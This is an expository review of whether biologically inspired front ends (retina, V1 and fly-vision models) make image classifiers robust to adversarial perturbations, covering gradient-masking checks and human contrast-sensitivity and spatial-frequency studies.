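A white-box attack can fail even when the network is easy to fool. If a front end rounds every pixel to one of a few values, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow, although harmful perturbations still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, and many proposed defences seemed to work only because of it.

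Reddy and colleagues ran several checks for it:

- An attack with no real limit on size should always succeed. Theirs reduced accuracy to 0% when pixels could change by half their range.
- Many small steps should work at least as well as one large step, and they did.
- A white-box attack should be stronger than a transfer attack. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet were much weaker than those computed through the front end.
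- Attacks that avoid the exact gradient should not do better. The researchers tried one that uses only the network's final decisions and another that replaces the gradient of awkward steps with an approximation. Both did worse than PGD.

Random responses cause a related problem. If a network adds fresh noise every time it receives a picture, each gradient points partly in a useful direction and partly in a random one. An attacker can average over several draws of the noise, r₁ to r_k, before taking a step:

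$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y;\, r_i)$$

Expectation over transformation averages an attack's gradients over several draws of a network's noise, so that the random parts tend to cancel and the shared part remains. Researchers can also draw the noise once and hold it fixed, which makes the network predictable during the test. Reddy and colleagues held the fixation points constant in almost all their experiments, and averaged over five draws in the one where the points were random.

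A recent model of the retina shows how much these checks matter. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated the electrical links, called gap junctions, through which neighbouring light receptors share current. Each pixel of a picture drives one model receptor, whose voltage V_i follows

$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i-E_L) + \sum_j g_{gap}(V_j-V_i) + I_i$$

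Here c is the cell's capacitance and I_i is the current that light produces. The first term on the right lets the voltage leak back towards its resting value E_L. The sum runs over the cell's neighbours, with current flowing in from those at a higher voltage and out to those at a lower one, so differences between adjacent pixels shrink. The model runs for 300 milliseconds of simulated time, and the peak voltage of each cell becomes the input to an ordinary network.

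Yue and colleagues trained three networks behind this filter on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Under PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.03 (about 8 levels out of 255), the networks were 48%, 68% and 44% accurate. Adding random black and white dots to the training pictures raised these accuracies to 83%, 69% and 85%. The first and third are close to the reported baseline of roughly 89%.

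But Yue and colleagues computed these attacks on the network alone, using the unfiltered picture, and only then passed the result through the model retina. They later rewrote the retinal filter as a 600-step recurrent network, which let gradients flow through it. Attacks computed through the filter succeeded, and its benefit disappeared. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

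Adversarial training protects networks much better than the filter, which offered no protection against white-box attacks. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against such attacks, with pixel changes of up to 8 levels. The filter's 44% to 68% should be compared with those networks' 64% against transfer attacks, although the grey pictures and different attacks make this comparison loose.

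Yue and colleagues argue that the brain may still benefit from such a filter, because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. This does not protect against an attacker outside the brain with a good model of the eye, who can calculate how a change in the picture alters the retina's output without needing those signals. The model does suggest that smoothing by gap junctions would stop perturbations made without taking the smoothing into account.

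### Noise, blur and faded colour

The network in Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, combines several limits of the eye and comes with better checks. The researchers wanted to know whether people are hard to fool because they constantly receive poor-quality input from the outer visual field. Their front end, R-Blur, processes a picture in five steps:

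1. It adds random noise to every pixel, to imitate the irregular firing of light receptors.
2. It makes a colour copy and a grey copy, which stand for the signals from cones and from rods (the receptors that work in dim light and do not distinguish colours).
3. It estimates how sharp colour vision and grey vision are at each pixel, from the pixel's distance to the fixation point.
4. It blurs each copy, more strongly where the estimated sharpness is low.
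5. It mixes the two copies, giving more weight to colour near the fixation point and more to grey further out.

If D is the estimated sharpness at a pixel and W is the width of the visual field in pixels, the blur at that pixel is a Gaussian with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \beta W(1-D)$$

with β set to 0.05. In a picture 224 pixels wide, σ reaches about 11 pixels. The mixed value is an average of the colour and grey values, v_c and v_g, weighted by sharpness:

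$$v = \frac{D_c v_c + D_g v_g}{D_c + D_g}$$

R-Blur uses a random fixation point during training. During testing, it averages the scores from five fixation points chosen by a separate network trained to predict human gaze.

Shah and Raj attacked the network with Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They used images from ImageNet and Ecoset, which contains photographs in 565 everyday categories. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.004, about one level out of 255, ordinary networks scored 0% on both sets, while R-Blur networks scored between 18% and 22%.

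Most of the evidence suggests that this gain is real. The researchers fixed the noise during testing and found that attacks with 50 steps were hardly stronger than those with 25. When they replaced R-Blur's true gradient with one that treated R-Blur as if it did nothing, the attack became weaker, so the true gradient had been helping the attack. Averaging gradients over ten draws of the noise made no difference, but this check means little if the noise was still fixed, since the ten gradients would be identical.

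R-Blur was also tested with a method that needs no gradient. The method gives the network 100,000 noisy copies of a picture and uses the consistency of its answers to calculate how far the picture could change without changing the majority answer. The guarantee applies to the majority answer over noisy copies rather than to a single answer, but the certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under attack. A network trained with noise alone did slightly better than R-Blur when the test noise matched the training noise. With stronger test noise, R-Blur did much better, by more than 10 percentage points on ImageNet at the largest certified change.

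The researchers then removed the parts of R-Blur one at a time, using ten Ecoset classes and attacks limited to 0.008, about two brightness levels. The full system was about 45% accurate under attack. Noise during training contributed most, followed by the uneven blur and then several fixation points. Fading the colours helped slightly. An even blur, nearly as strong as R-Blur's maximum, made the network only slightly more robust and reduced its accuracy on clean pictures.

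Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random changes barely protected their network, but their noise was no larger than the perturbation. In the R-Blur networks that Shah and Raj certified, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.125, or about 32 levels, which is many times larger than the two-level attack. To name objects under that much noise, a network has to learn features that survive it.

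These results give only limited support to an explanation based on poor acuity. Noise improved robustness more than blur did. If R-Blur worked mainly by wiping out the perturbation, more blur should give more protection, but raising β above 0.01, a fifth of the value the researchers chose, made no significant difference. Shah and Raj hypothesize that seeing the world at several levels of quality teaches people to ignore fine textures and patterns. The cause would then be peripheral, but the lasting change would be in what later stages have learned.

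### Textures in the outer visual field

Vision away from the point of gaze is limited by more than blur. People can often tell that several letters are present there without being able to say which is which, as though the brain kept a summary of each region but lost the exact arrangement. Models of this process divide a picture into regions that grow with distance from the point of gaze, and keep only texture statistics for each one.

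In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) asked whether adversarially trained networks discard similar information. They synthesized images rather than building a front end, starting from noise and adjusting it until a network's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to a real photograph. They did this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an ordinary one, and made a third set of images with a texture model.

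Twelve people then tried to tell the images apart while looking at the centre of the screen. In one task, three images appeared away from the centre, one after another, for 100 milliseconds each, and people picked the odd one out. In the other, people saw an image at the centre and chose which of two images further out matched it.

People could almost always tell the ordinary network's images from the original photographs, however far from the centre they appeared. With the adversarially trained network's images, people's performance fell steadily with distance and neared chance just beyond 30 degrees. It fell in much the same way with the texture model's images.

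The ordinary network's images are a weak control because they look so unlike the photographs that even poor vision can detect the difference. Harrington and Deza had also matched the texture model's images to those from the adversarially trained network, using an automatic measure of distortion, so the two sets were bound to be somewhat similar in difficulty. A better control would be images with equally mild distortions of another kind, which people might still notice further from the centre.

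Even an exact match would not favour a peripheral explanation. The texture models imitate both vision away from the centre of gaze and V2, which comes after V1. Summarizing textures would then be a central process that mainly affects the outer visual field.

The match also does not show that texture summaries make anyone harder to fool. Shah and Raj mention a more direct test by Gant and colleagues (2021), who trained a network on pictures that had passed through a transform of this kind. The network was 40% accurate under an attack limited to 0.005, a little over one level. The attack took only five steps, so a longer one might have lowered the accuracy.

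### A fixed model of V1

The best-known V1 front end is the VOneBlock, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020). It replaces the first layers of an ordinary network to form a VOneNet. Training adjusts only the later layers, since the VOneBlock's settings come from recordings of V1 neurons.

Its filters are Gabor functions, which respond to stripes of a particular orientation and width within a small patch:

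$$G(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f u+\phi)$$

Here u is the position across the stripes, v is the position along them, f is the spatial frequency, and φ sets where the light and dark stripes fall. The exponential makes the response fade towards the edge of the patch.

V1 contains two main types of neuron that respond to such stripes. A simple cell responds when light and dark fall in the right places, and a model can imitate it by setting the negative outputs of one filter to zero. A complex cell also responds best to one orientation, but its response depends much less on where the light and dark parts fall. The usual model takes two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs, adds them, and takes the square root. The VOneBlock then adds noise, because a real neuron's response to the same picture varies.

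Shah and Raj tested the VOneBlock, R-Blur and the uneven sampling of Reddy and colleagues with the same attack. They also tested an adversarially trained network and, as a non-biological control, a network that averaged its scores over five rotated, shifted and sheared copies of each picture. The common corruptions columns give accuracy on pictures with ordinary damage such as fog, blur or heavy compression.

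| Network | Attacked: Ecoset | Attacked: ImageNet | Clean: Ecoset | Clean: ImageNet | Common corruptions: Ecoset | Common corruptions: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 0.8% | 0.1% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 39.4% | 33.6% |
| Five altered copies | 3.6% | 2.0% | 67.6% | 68.3% | 35.8% | 30.8% |
| Uneven sampling | 4.5% | 2.2% | 71.1% | 67.7% | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| VOneBlock | 16.1% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 68.7% | 40.7% | 35.8% |
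| R-Blur | 23.8% | 17.2% | 63.3% | 60.5% | 45.6% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 47.5% | 43.5% | 61.1% | 61.3% | 38.5% | 34.2% |

Uneven sampling had looked promising on ten ImageNet classes, but here it was barely better than averaging over altered copies of the image. The VOneBlock improved accuracy under attack far more, with little or no loss on clean images. Shah and Raj fixed its noise during testing, so changing noise did not distort the gradient used to construct the attacks. Adversarially trained networks were still about three times as accurate under attack as those with the VOneBlock on Ecoset, and more than three times as accurate on ImageNet. However, they had the advantage of being trained on very similar attacks, with pixel changes of up to 0.008.

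Adversarial training barely improved accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as fog or compression, while R-Blur improved it by five or six points. Resistance to these corruptions is therefore not a reliable sign of resistance to adversarial perturbations.

Robustness and similarity to V1 also appear to be linked in networks without a built-in model of V1. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets with recordings from 166 macaque V1 neurons. The adversarially trained networks predicted the neurons' responses better.

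Kong and colleagues also looked at how each system divides its activity between broad and fine features of a picture. If we rank the patterns of activity by how much they vary across pictures, the variance of the nth pattern falls roughly as n^−α. According to a theory by Stringer and colleagues, when α is below 1, a tiny change in the picture can produce a very large change in the response. Kong and colleagues found that α was close to 1 in macaque V1. It was higher in their adversarially trained networks than in their ordinary ones, but still well below 1.

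Adversarial training also moved the networks' preferred spatial frequencies slightly closer to those of V1. On a similarity score where higher values mean a closer match, ResNet-50 rose from 0.763 to 0.817 and ResNet-18 from 0.771 to 0.790. ResNet-18's gain is smaller than the variation between repeated simulations, which exceeded 0.03.

These findings suggest that some of what makes a network robust also makes it resemble V1, but they do not show that the resemblance itself protects it. Adversarially trained networks match V1 imperfectly, yet Shah and Raj found that adversarial training made networks far more resistant to attacks than a front end designed from V1 recordings did.

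### Adding the retina and thalamus

The VOneBlock receives raw pixels, whereas V1 receives a signal that the retina and thalamus have already processed. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds a RetinaBlock to model this earlier processing. The paper calls a network with only this block a RetinaNet, and one with the RetinaBlock followed by the VOneBlock an EVNet, for "early vision".

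The RetinaBlock first subtracts the average brightness around each point and divides by it, so dim and bright scenes produce similar signals. It then applies centre–surround filters, which compare a small central area with a wider area around it. Three of its four channels compare colours, as the retina's midget cells do. The fourth does not distinguish colours and adjusts to local contrast, like the retina's parasol cells.

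Piper and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures, and tested them on 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. The gains below are relative to the same network's accuracy without a front end, so they are not percentage points.

| Front end | Gain on corrupted pictures, ResNet18 | Gain on corrupted pictures, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 stage only | 10.3% | 2.8% |
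| Retina and thalamus stage only | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The combined gain from the two stages was smaller than the sum of their separate gains for ResNet18 and larger for VGG16. In both networks, each stage added to the gain from the other. Clean accuracy with both stages was about 96% of its original value.

Piper and colleagues think the retina stage helps by making the network less sensitive to brightness and contrast, though they did not test the parts of the RetinaBlock separately. In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) found that a similar contrast filter helps networks trained on daytime streets to interpret streets at night, which fits this explanation. The retina stage probably did not help by removing fine detail, because adding it before the V1 stage lowered the average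 spatial frequency that the V1 units preferred only from 2.97 to 2.85 cycles per degree.

None of these gains came from adversarial tests. Adversarial training had very different effects on the two kinds of damage, so the EVNet results provide little evidence about whether the retina protects people from deliberate perturbations. They do show how to separate the eye's contribution from V1's, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison under a white-box attack.

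### A fly's visual system under attack

A front end usually imitates a few known properties of early vision. Models of the fruit fly can go further, because researchers have mapped the connections between its individual neurons. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, attacked FlyNet, a model with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections taken from that map. Earlier researchers had trained only 734 of its parameters, using the movement in an animated film.

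The task was to judge whether an approaching object would hit the fly. A small artificial network did this using the activity of FlyNet's motion-detecting neurons. The attacker could change the pattern on the object's surface but not the object's path.

FlyNet coped well with flicker, noise and similar damage, but its accuracy collapsed on optimized surface patterns. This was true even when the attack estimated the useful direction by trial and error instead of calculating gradients. The researchers also tested two networks that worked in the same way but lacked the fly's detailed wiring, one with about five times as many connections as FlyNet and one with the same number. FlyNet was the least robust of the three under every adversarial attack.

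This control is useful but imperfect. It tests whether biological detail improves on what a similar network can do without it. However, the comparison network with the same number of connections had about 1.5 million trainable parameters, and the researchers tested only one trained copy of each network. They also did not compare FlyNet with an adversarially trained network.

They were able to say why the attack worked. Flies detect motion by comparing the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier. For an inner point i, an outer point j and a delay τ, the comparison is

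$$g(\tau)=\big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t)-C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\big\rangle$$

where C is the brightness at a point relative to the whole scene, and the brackets mean an average over time and over pairs of points. If patterns spread outwards, as they do when an object approaches, g is positive. The adversarial patterns made it negative, so the approaching object produced signals of contraction.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues then designed patterns to lower g, without using FlyNet. These patterns reduced the estimated probability of a collision to about 0.3, while patterns that raised g left it above 0.8. A known illusion also reverses g. When a moving pattern swaps light and dark between frames, real flies turn as if it were moving the other way, and people see reversed motion too.

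A model of an animal's early vision can therefore have an adversarial weakness that corresponds to one in the living animal. Nobody has yet shown the optimized patterns to flies, which would be the natural next test. The result concerns motion vision in an insect and cannot explain how people recognize objects, but it is a reason to doubt that biological wiring is robust simply because it evolved.

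### From a more robust network to human vision

Adding a simulated retina or primary visual cortex can make a network more robust, but this doesn't show that the corresponding stage explains why people are robust. Adversarial training produces larger gains against the same attack without simulating either stage, so a method's success in a network doesn't show that people rely on it.

Some of the helpful components are not specific to early vision. Noise was the most important part of R-Blur, but neurons are noisy throughout the brain. If noise in a later layer helped just as much, the gain from noise would no longer favour a peripheral explanation. Testing this would require adding noise of comparable strength at different depths and retraining the network each time.

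It would also help to separate the effect of filtering the picture from the effect of learning with filtered pictures. Researchers could train one network with a front end and another without, then attack each with the front end present and absent. If the first network stayed robust without its front end, its later layers must have learned something protective. If adding the front end made the ordinary network robust without further training, the filtering itself would be responsible. Researchers would also need to check accuracy on clean pictures in every condition, because a network may perform badly on input unlike its training data.

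The sizes of the perturbations are another reason for caution. R-Blur's accuracy on the large picture sets was about 20% when pixels changed by one level out of 255. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people with unlimited time named 86.5% of cats and dogs correctly after changes of up to 32 levels. However, the people chose between only two answers and faced transfer attacks, while R-Blur faced attacks designed for it. The gap is too large to dismiss, but measuring it properly would require people and R-Blur networks to classify the same altered pictures with the same choice of answers.

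These front-end studies also did not test their perturbations on people. If R-Blur or the VOneBlock reproduces what protects human vision, perturbations computed through it should affect people more than equally strong ones computed without it.

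## Whether people resist perturbations because they miss fine detail

One peripheral explanation is that networks use patterns too fine and faint for human eyes to transmit. This is simpler than an explanation based on a front end modelled on the retina or V1, which changes several things about a picture at once. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) starts from a similar assumption, that people often fail to notice changes at high spatial frequencies. Perturbations do tend to be fine. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) analysed perturbations made for eleven groups of convolutional networks and found that the perturbations' power rose from low to high spatial frequencies in every group.

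People also miss small perturbations. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot altered images. They did poorly with the smallest changes, spotted a majority of the images once pixel values changed by 4 levels out of 255, and succeeded more than 80% of the time at 8 levels. In the tests by Shah and Raj, a change of about one level reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero. So with changes of one to three levels, a network may well respond to something that people cannot see. At 32 levels, the limit Elsayed and colleagues used, people see the perturbation but usually still name the object.

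### How faint a pattern people can see

Vision scientists measure the visibility of faint patterns with gratings, which are stripes that shade smoothly between light and dark. If the brightest part of a grating has intensity I_max and the darkest has I_min, its contrast is

$$C = \frac{I_{max}-I_{min}}{I_{max}+I_{min}}$$

The threshold is the lowest contrast at which a person can reliably tell the grating from a plain grey field. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so someone with a threshold of 0.5% has a sensitivity of 200.

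People's sensitivity to a striped pattern depends on how fine the stripes are. According to *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025), it peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, though the exact peak varies with brightness and other conditions. Sensitivity falls for coarser stripes because neighbouring cells suppress one another, which weakens the response to gradual changes such as a shadow across a wall. It falls for finer stripes because the eye's optics blur them together.

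This curve describes a person's overall performance, from the cornea to the button press. When a person misses a fine grating, the detail may have been lost in the lens, the retina or the cortex.

### Dividing the loss between stages

Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, set out a way to divide up the loss. An ideal observer is a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information available at some point. The method has three steps:

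1. Describe the two stimuli that the person must tell apart, including the random arrival of light.
2. Model what the eye does to them, up to a chosen stage.
3. Calculate the best performance that anyone could achieve from the output of that stage.

Comparing an ideal observer's performance at successive stages of the visual system shows how much information is lost between them. The difference between its performance at the last stage analyzed and a real person's shows how much is lost in all later processing.

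Even a perfect eye would have a threshold, because photons arrive at random. A receptor that absorbs N photons on average will absorb somewhat more or fewer on any one occasion, typically by about √N. For a faint grating of contrast c, the ideal observer's ability to tell it from plain grey, written d′, is approximately

$$d' = c\sqrt{N\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where s_i is the height of the stripe pattern at receptor i, from −1 to 1. Four times as much light therefore halves the threshold. A larger patch also helps, because it adds receptors to the sum. If a patch always contains seven stripes, it shrinks as the stripes become finer, and its area falls with the square of the spatial frequency. The threshold then rises in proportion to spatial frequency before the eye has blurred anything.

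Banks, Geisler and Bennett tested two people in 1987 with patches of this kind, from 5 to 40 cycles per degree, at three brightness levels. The ideal observer, given only the optics and the receptors, reproduced the shape of both people's sensitivity curves almost exactly, but the people needed 20 to 30 times as much contrast as it did. A later experiment reduced the gap to a factor of about 4 by using fewer stripes and adding a faint grating to both stimuli.

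The optics and receptors remove fine detail, as the hypothesis requires. The neural stages then lose a good deal more, but in this experiment they lost about the same proportion at every spatial frequency. The calculation no longer fits below 3 cycles per degree, because people become less sensitive to coarse stripes for reasons unrelated to optics.

The result depends on the size of the patch, which matters for adversarial images because a perturbation usually covers the whole picture. An ideal observer gains from every extra stripe, while people gain only up to a certain number. Geisler notes that with large gratings the neural stages therefore do lose more of the information about fine patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that perturbations fool networks because tiny changes add up across some 150,000 inputs. A visual system that sums fine patterns only over small areas could not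 add them up in the same way.

A limit on adding up fine detail across the scene, rather than on seeing it, might protect people even from fine patterns that the eye transmits well. Neurons in the visual cortex that prefer fine patterns respond to small areas of the scene, so the limit may arise in V1. That would make it peripheral in the wider sense.

Later models extend the calculation further into the retina. Cottaris, Wandell and Brainard (2026), in *An image-computable spatio-chromatic receptive field model*, simulated midget ganglion cells, which carry much of the retina's output to the brain. At the fovea, the centre of each cell's receptive field draws on a single cone, so the cells pass on fine detail well and most of the loss comes from optical blur. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* also attributes the loss at the cones mainly to blur.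 Further out, the optics are worse and the cells pool more cones, two or three at 6 degrees from the fovea and six to nine at 20 degrees.

Cottaris and colleagues chose the amount of noise in their model's cells arbitrarily, so the model predicts the shape of the sensitivity curve but not the actual thresholds. Rodríguez, Giménez and Malo (2026), in *Information in a recurrent Retina-V1 network with realistic noise, feedback and nonlinearities*, instead adjusted early and late noise separately until their model reproduced human judgments of contrast. Estimates like these could eventually help determine how much of the loss that Geisler's analysis leaves unassigned occurs in the retina and how much in the cortex.

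Researchers could also apply the method directly to adversarial images. *Preneural limitations on letter identification in central and peripheral vision* extended it from a choice between two gratings to a choice among all letters of the alphabet. If the two stimuli were a clean photograph and its altered version, the same calculation would show how much of the perturbation reaches the cones or the ganglion cells.

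### A change of two levels

As an example, a picture could have the dimensions that Elsayed and colleagues used, 256 pixels across 14.2 degrees, and carry the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, two levels up or down. The finest pattern that such a picture can hold, alternating light and dark pixels, has about 9 cycles per degree.

The pixel values alternate between 130 and 126 around a mid-grey of 128, which gives a contrast of 4/256, or 1.6%, in pixel values. On a standard display, luminance rises roughly as the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so the contrast in luminance is about 3.4%.

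This pattern would be too faint to see only if a person's contrast threshold at 9 cycles per degree were above 3.4%. In good light, someone looking straight at a large, steady grating this fine typically needs about 1% contrast to see it, so the pattern should be visible at the fovea under favourable conditions. Human thresholds are often so low that rounding pixel values to 8 bits introduces errors larger than the thresholds, which is why Cai and colleagues had to give their networks decimal pixel values.

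At the edge of the picture, 7 degrees from the centre, the optics and the pooling of cones raise the threshold considerably, so the same pattern may be invisible. Thresholds also depend on direction. *Modeling visual performance differences 'around' the visual field* reports that at 4.5 degrees from the point of gaze, people need about 25% more contrast above and below it than to the left and right.

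A real perturbation is harder to see than this grating. It spreads its two levels over many spatial frequencies and orientations, so no single component has the full contrast. The edges and textures of the photograph beneath it also make it harder to detect, and a brief exposure raises the detection threshold further. A dim screen or reflected light lowers contrast, and a browser that enlarges the picture may smooth away its finest pattern. People at home also choose their own viewing distance, and doubling it raises the finest pattern from 9 to 18 cycles per degree.

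Two levels is therefore close to the limit of what people can see, falling above or below it depending on the conditions. This fits the slight but detectable bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found at this size. Limited contrast sensitivity plausibly explains much of why such small changes affect people so little.

For a change of 32 levels, however, the same calculation gives a nominal contrast of 25% and a contrast of about 50% on a standard display. Much of that perturbation should be easy to see at the fovea, even after allowing for the photograph and the spread of frequencies.

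### Whether networks share human thresholds

Another part of the hypothesis is that networks respond to faint patterns that people miss. Cai and colleagues tested this on 45 models, using simple patterns rather than adversarial images. Most were foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of images for use in many tasks.

Each model received a pair of images, such as a faint patch of stripes and a plain grey field. A network cannot press a button to report that it sees a difference, so the researchers compared its internal responses to the two images. If F_T and F_R are the lists of numbers that the network produces for the test and reference images, the difference is the angle between them:

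$$S = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\|F_T\|\,\|F_R\|}\right)$$

A value of 0 means the two responses point in the same direction. The researchers treated the images as having 60 pixels per degree, typical of a modern monitor, and varied the contrast from half to twice the human threshold. If a model had humanlike thresholds, its response would depend on how far the contrast was above or below the human threshold, not on how fine the stripes were. They scored this with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

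They also tested contrast masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. The last test was for contrast constancy. When people adjust one faint grating until its contrast looks the same as another's, the physical contrasts they need are very different, in line with their sensitivity curve. If both gratings are easy to see, people match the physical contrasts almost exactly, whatever the spatial frequencies.

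The table gives the best score that any version of two leading model families achieved, alongside the score of ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure designed to imitate early human vision. Cai and colleagues also list scores without any encoder, which presumably come from comparing the images' raw values.

| Test | No encoder | Best DINOv2 | Best OpenCLIP | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
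| Detecting grey stripes of different fineness | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Masking by a matching grating | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Contrast constancy (error, so lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The models matched people well on masking and poorly on detection. Only nine versions of the foundation models did better than no encoder at detecting grey stripes of different fineness. Cai and colleagues suggest that training pictures contain many patterns on top of other patterns but few faint patterns on plain backgrounds. They also reason that if networks trained on natural images do not develop a human characteristic, it probably comes from the biology of the eye and brain rather than from the statistics of scenes. On that reasoning, the detection result favours the first half of the hypothesis, that human thresholds reflect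 limits networks do not have.

The other half of the explanation has less support. The foundation models that Cai and colleagues tested tended to be less sensitive than people to low contrast, and some showed no difference in response for most patterns near the human threshold. A network can thus fail to register a faint grating that a person would see. But an adversarial attack needs only one faint pattern that changes the network's answer, even if the network is insensitive to faint patterns in general. Cai and colleagues did not attack the models, so their results cannot show how well the models would resist such a pattern.

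The masking result suggests that masking does not explain why people resist perturbations that fool models. A photograph's texture makes a perturbation harder for people to see, but it seems to make added patterns harder for the better foundation models to detect in much the same way.

Contrast constancy is a further problem for the hypothesis when perturbations are larger. Blur in the eye weakens fine stripes more than coarse ones, yet people see both as having about the same contrast once they are well above threshold, so later processing must compensate for the blur. The networks' scores on this test are less informative, because raw pixels with no encoder scored about as well as the best DINOv2 model. The contrast of raw pixel values doesn't depend on how fine the stripes are, so a network only needs to preserve it.

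### The band that people use to recognize objects

An observer can see a pattern without using it to name an object. To find which spatial frequencies matter for recognition, researchers can add noise to one band at a time. If noise in a band causes errors, the observer was probably relying on information in that band. This method, called critical-band masking, began in research on hearing. A version of it also works with recent AI systems. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that noise impaired two such models most at the spatial frequencies where they were most sensitive to contrast.

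Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used critical-band masking to compare 14 people with 76 networks. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced them to 20% of their original contrast so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. They left some pictures without noise and added noise to the rest in one of seven spatial-frequency bands, each an octave wide (its highest frequency was twice its lowest). The noise had one of four standard deviations, from 0.02 to 0.16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

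People took the test online, looking at each picture for as long as they liked and choosing one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". For the networks, the researchers combined ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the same 16. They found the noise strength in each band that reduced accuracy to 50% and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of this curve is the width of the observer's "channel", the range of spatial frequencies the observer uses to recognize objects.

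The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred on about 40 cycles per image, so it ran from 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. People could ignore noise that was coarser or finer than their channel, but this noise made the networks misclassify objects.

The one-octave figure is less precise than it looks. The human curve is centred exactly halfway between two neighbouring noise bands and is close to zero at all the others. This suggests that only two of the seven bands reduced people's performance enough to affect the fit, and that the width depends heavily on the assumed bell shape. Noise stronger than 0.16 might also have revealed that people make some use of the other bands. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54. The networks' channels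 are still wider than that average, but the narrowest is only about 1.6 times as wide.

### Whether the eye sets the channel

People can see the noise they ignore outside the human channel, so the eye does not set the channel's limits. In a picture with an average brightness of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 has a contrast of about 32%, far above the detection threshold for most of the spatial frequencies involved. It is especially hard to attribute people's resistance to coarse noise to poor acuity, because blur removes fine patterns and leaves coarse ones.

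People also use finer detail when a task requires it. Subramanian and colleagues cite Lieber and colleagues, who found that people depend on higher spatial frequencies to tell patches of texture apart. The early visual system contains many filters, each tuned to its own band, and earlier studies found that people read letters through a single channel of similar width (1.6 ± 0.7 octaves). Recognition thus appears to select from what early vision provides. The filters may be in V1, but the selection would be a central process.

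A simulated V1 does not seem to narrow the channel either. The fitted curve is about 4.2 octaves wide for a VOneNet, one of the 76 networks, and 4.0 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Both fits are uncertain by half an octave or more, and one pair of networks is not conclusive, but there is no sign of the large narrowing that would make the network resemble a person.

The position of the channel is harder to explain than its width. Subramanian and colleagues measured it in cycles per image and do not report how far people sat from their screens. If the pictures were 14.2 degrees wide, the channel ran from 2 to 4 cycles per degree, where contrast sensitivity peaks. The eye might then influence which band people use, even though they can see the others. If the pictures were 3.7 degrees wide, as in the tests by Cai and colleagues, it ran from 7.5 to 15 cycles per degree, well above the peak.

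Repeating the test at several viewing distances would show whether recognition or the eye sets the channel's spatial frequency. If recognition sets it, the channel should stay at the same number of cycles per image when a person moves back, because the object's parts keep their size relative to the picture. The channel should instead stay at the same number of cycles per degree if the eye sets it.

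A narrow channel for recognition would explain how people can see a perturbation and still name the object. Much of a typical perturbation lies above 56 cycles per image, and people seem to make little use of those frequencies to recognize objects. This explanation would be central, even though it concerns fine detail. If it is right, perturbations confined to 28 to 56 cycles per image should mislead people more than equally visible ones outside that range.

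### The channel and adversarial robustness

If a narrow channel protects people, networks with narrower channels should be harder to fool. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by attacking 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 32 steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 0.1, or about 26 levels out of 255. Across all the networks, they found no significant relation between channel width and accuracy under attack.

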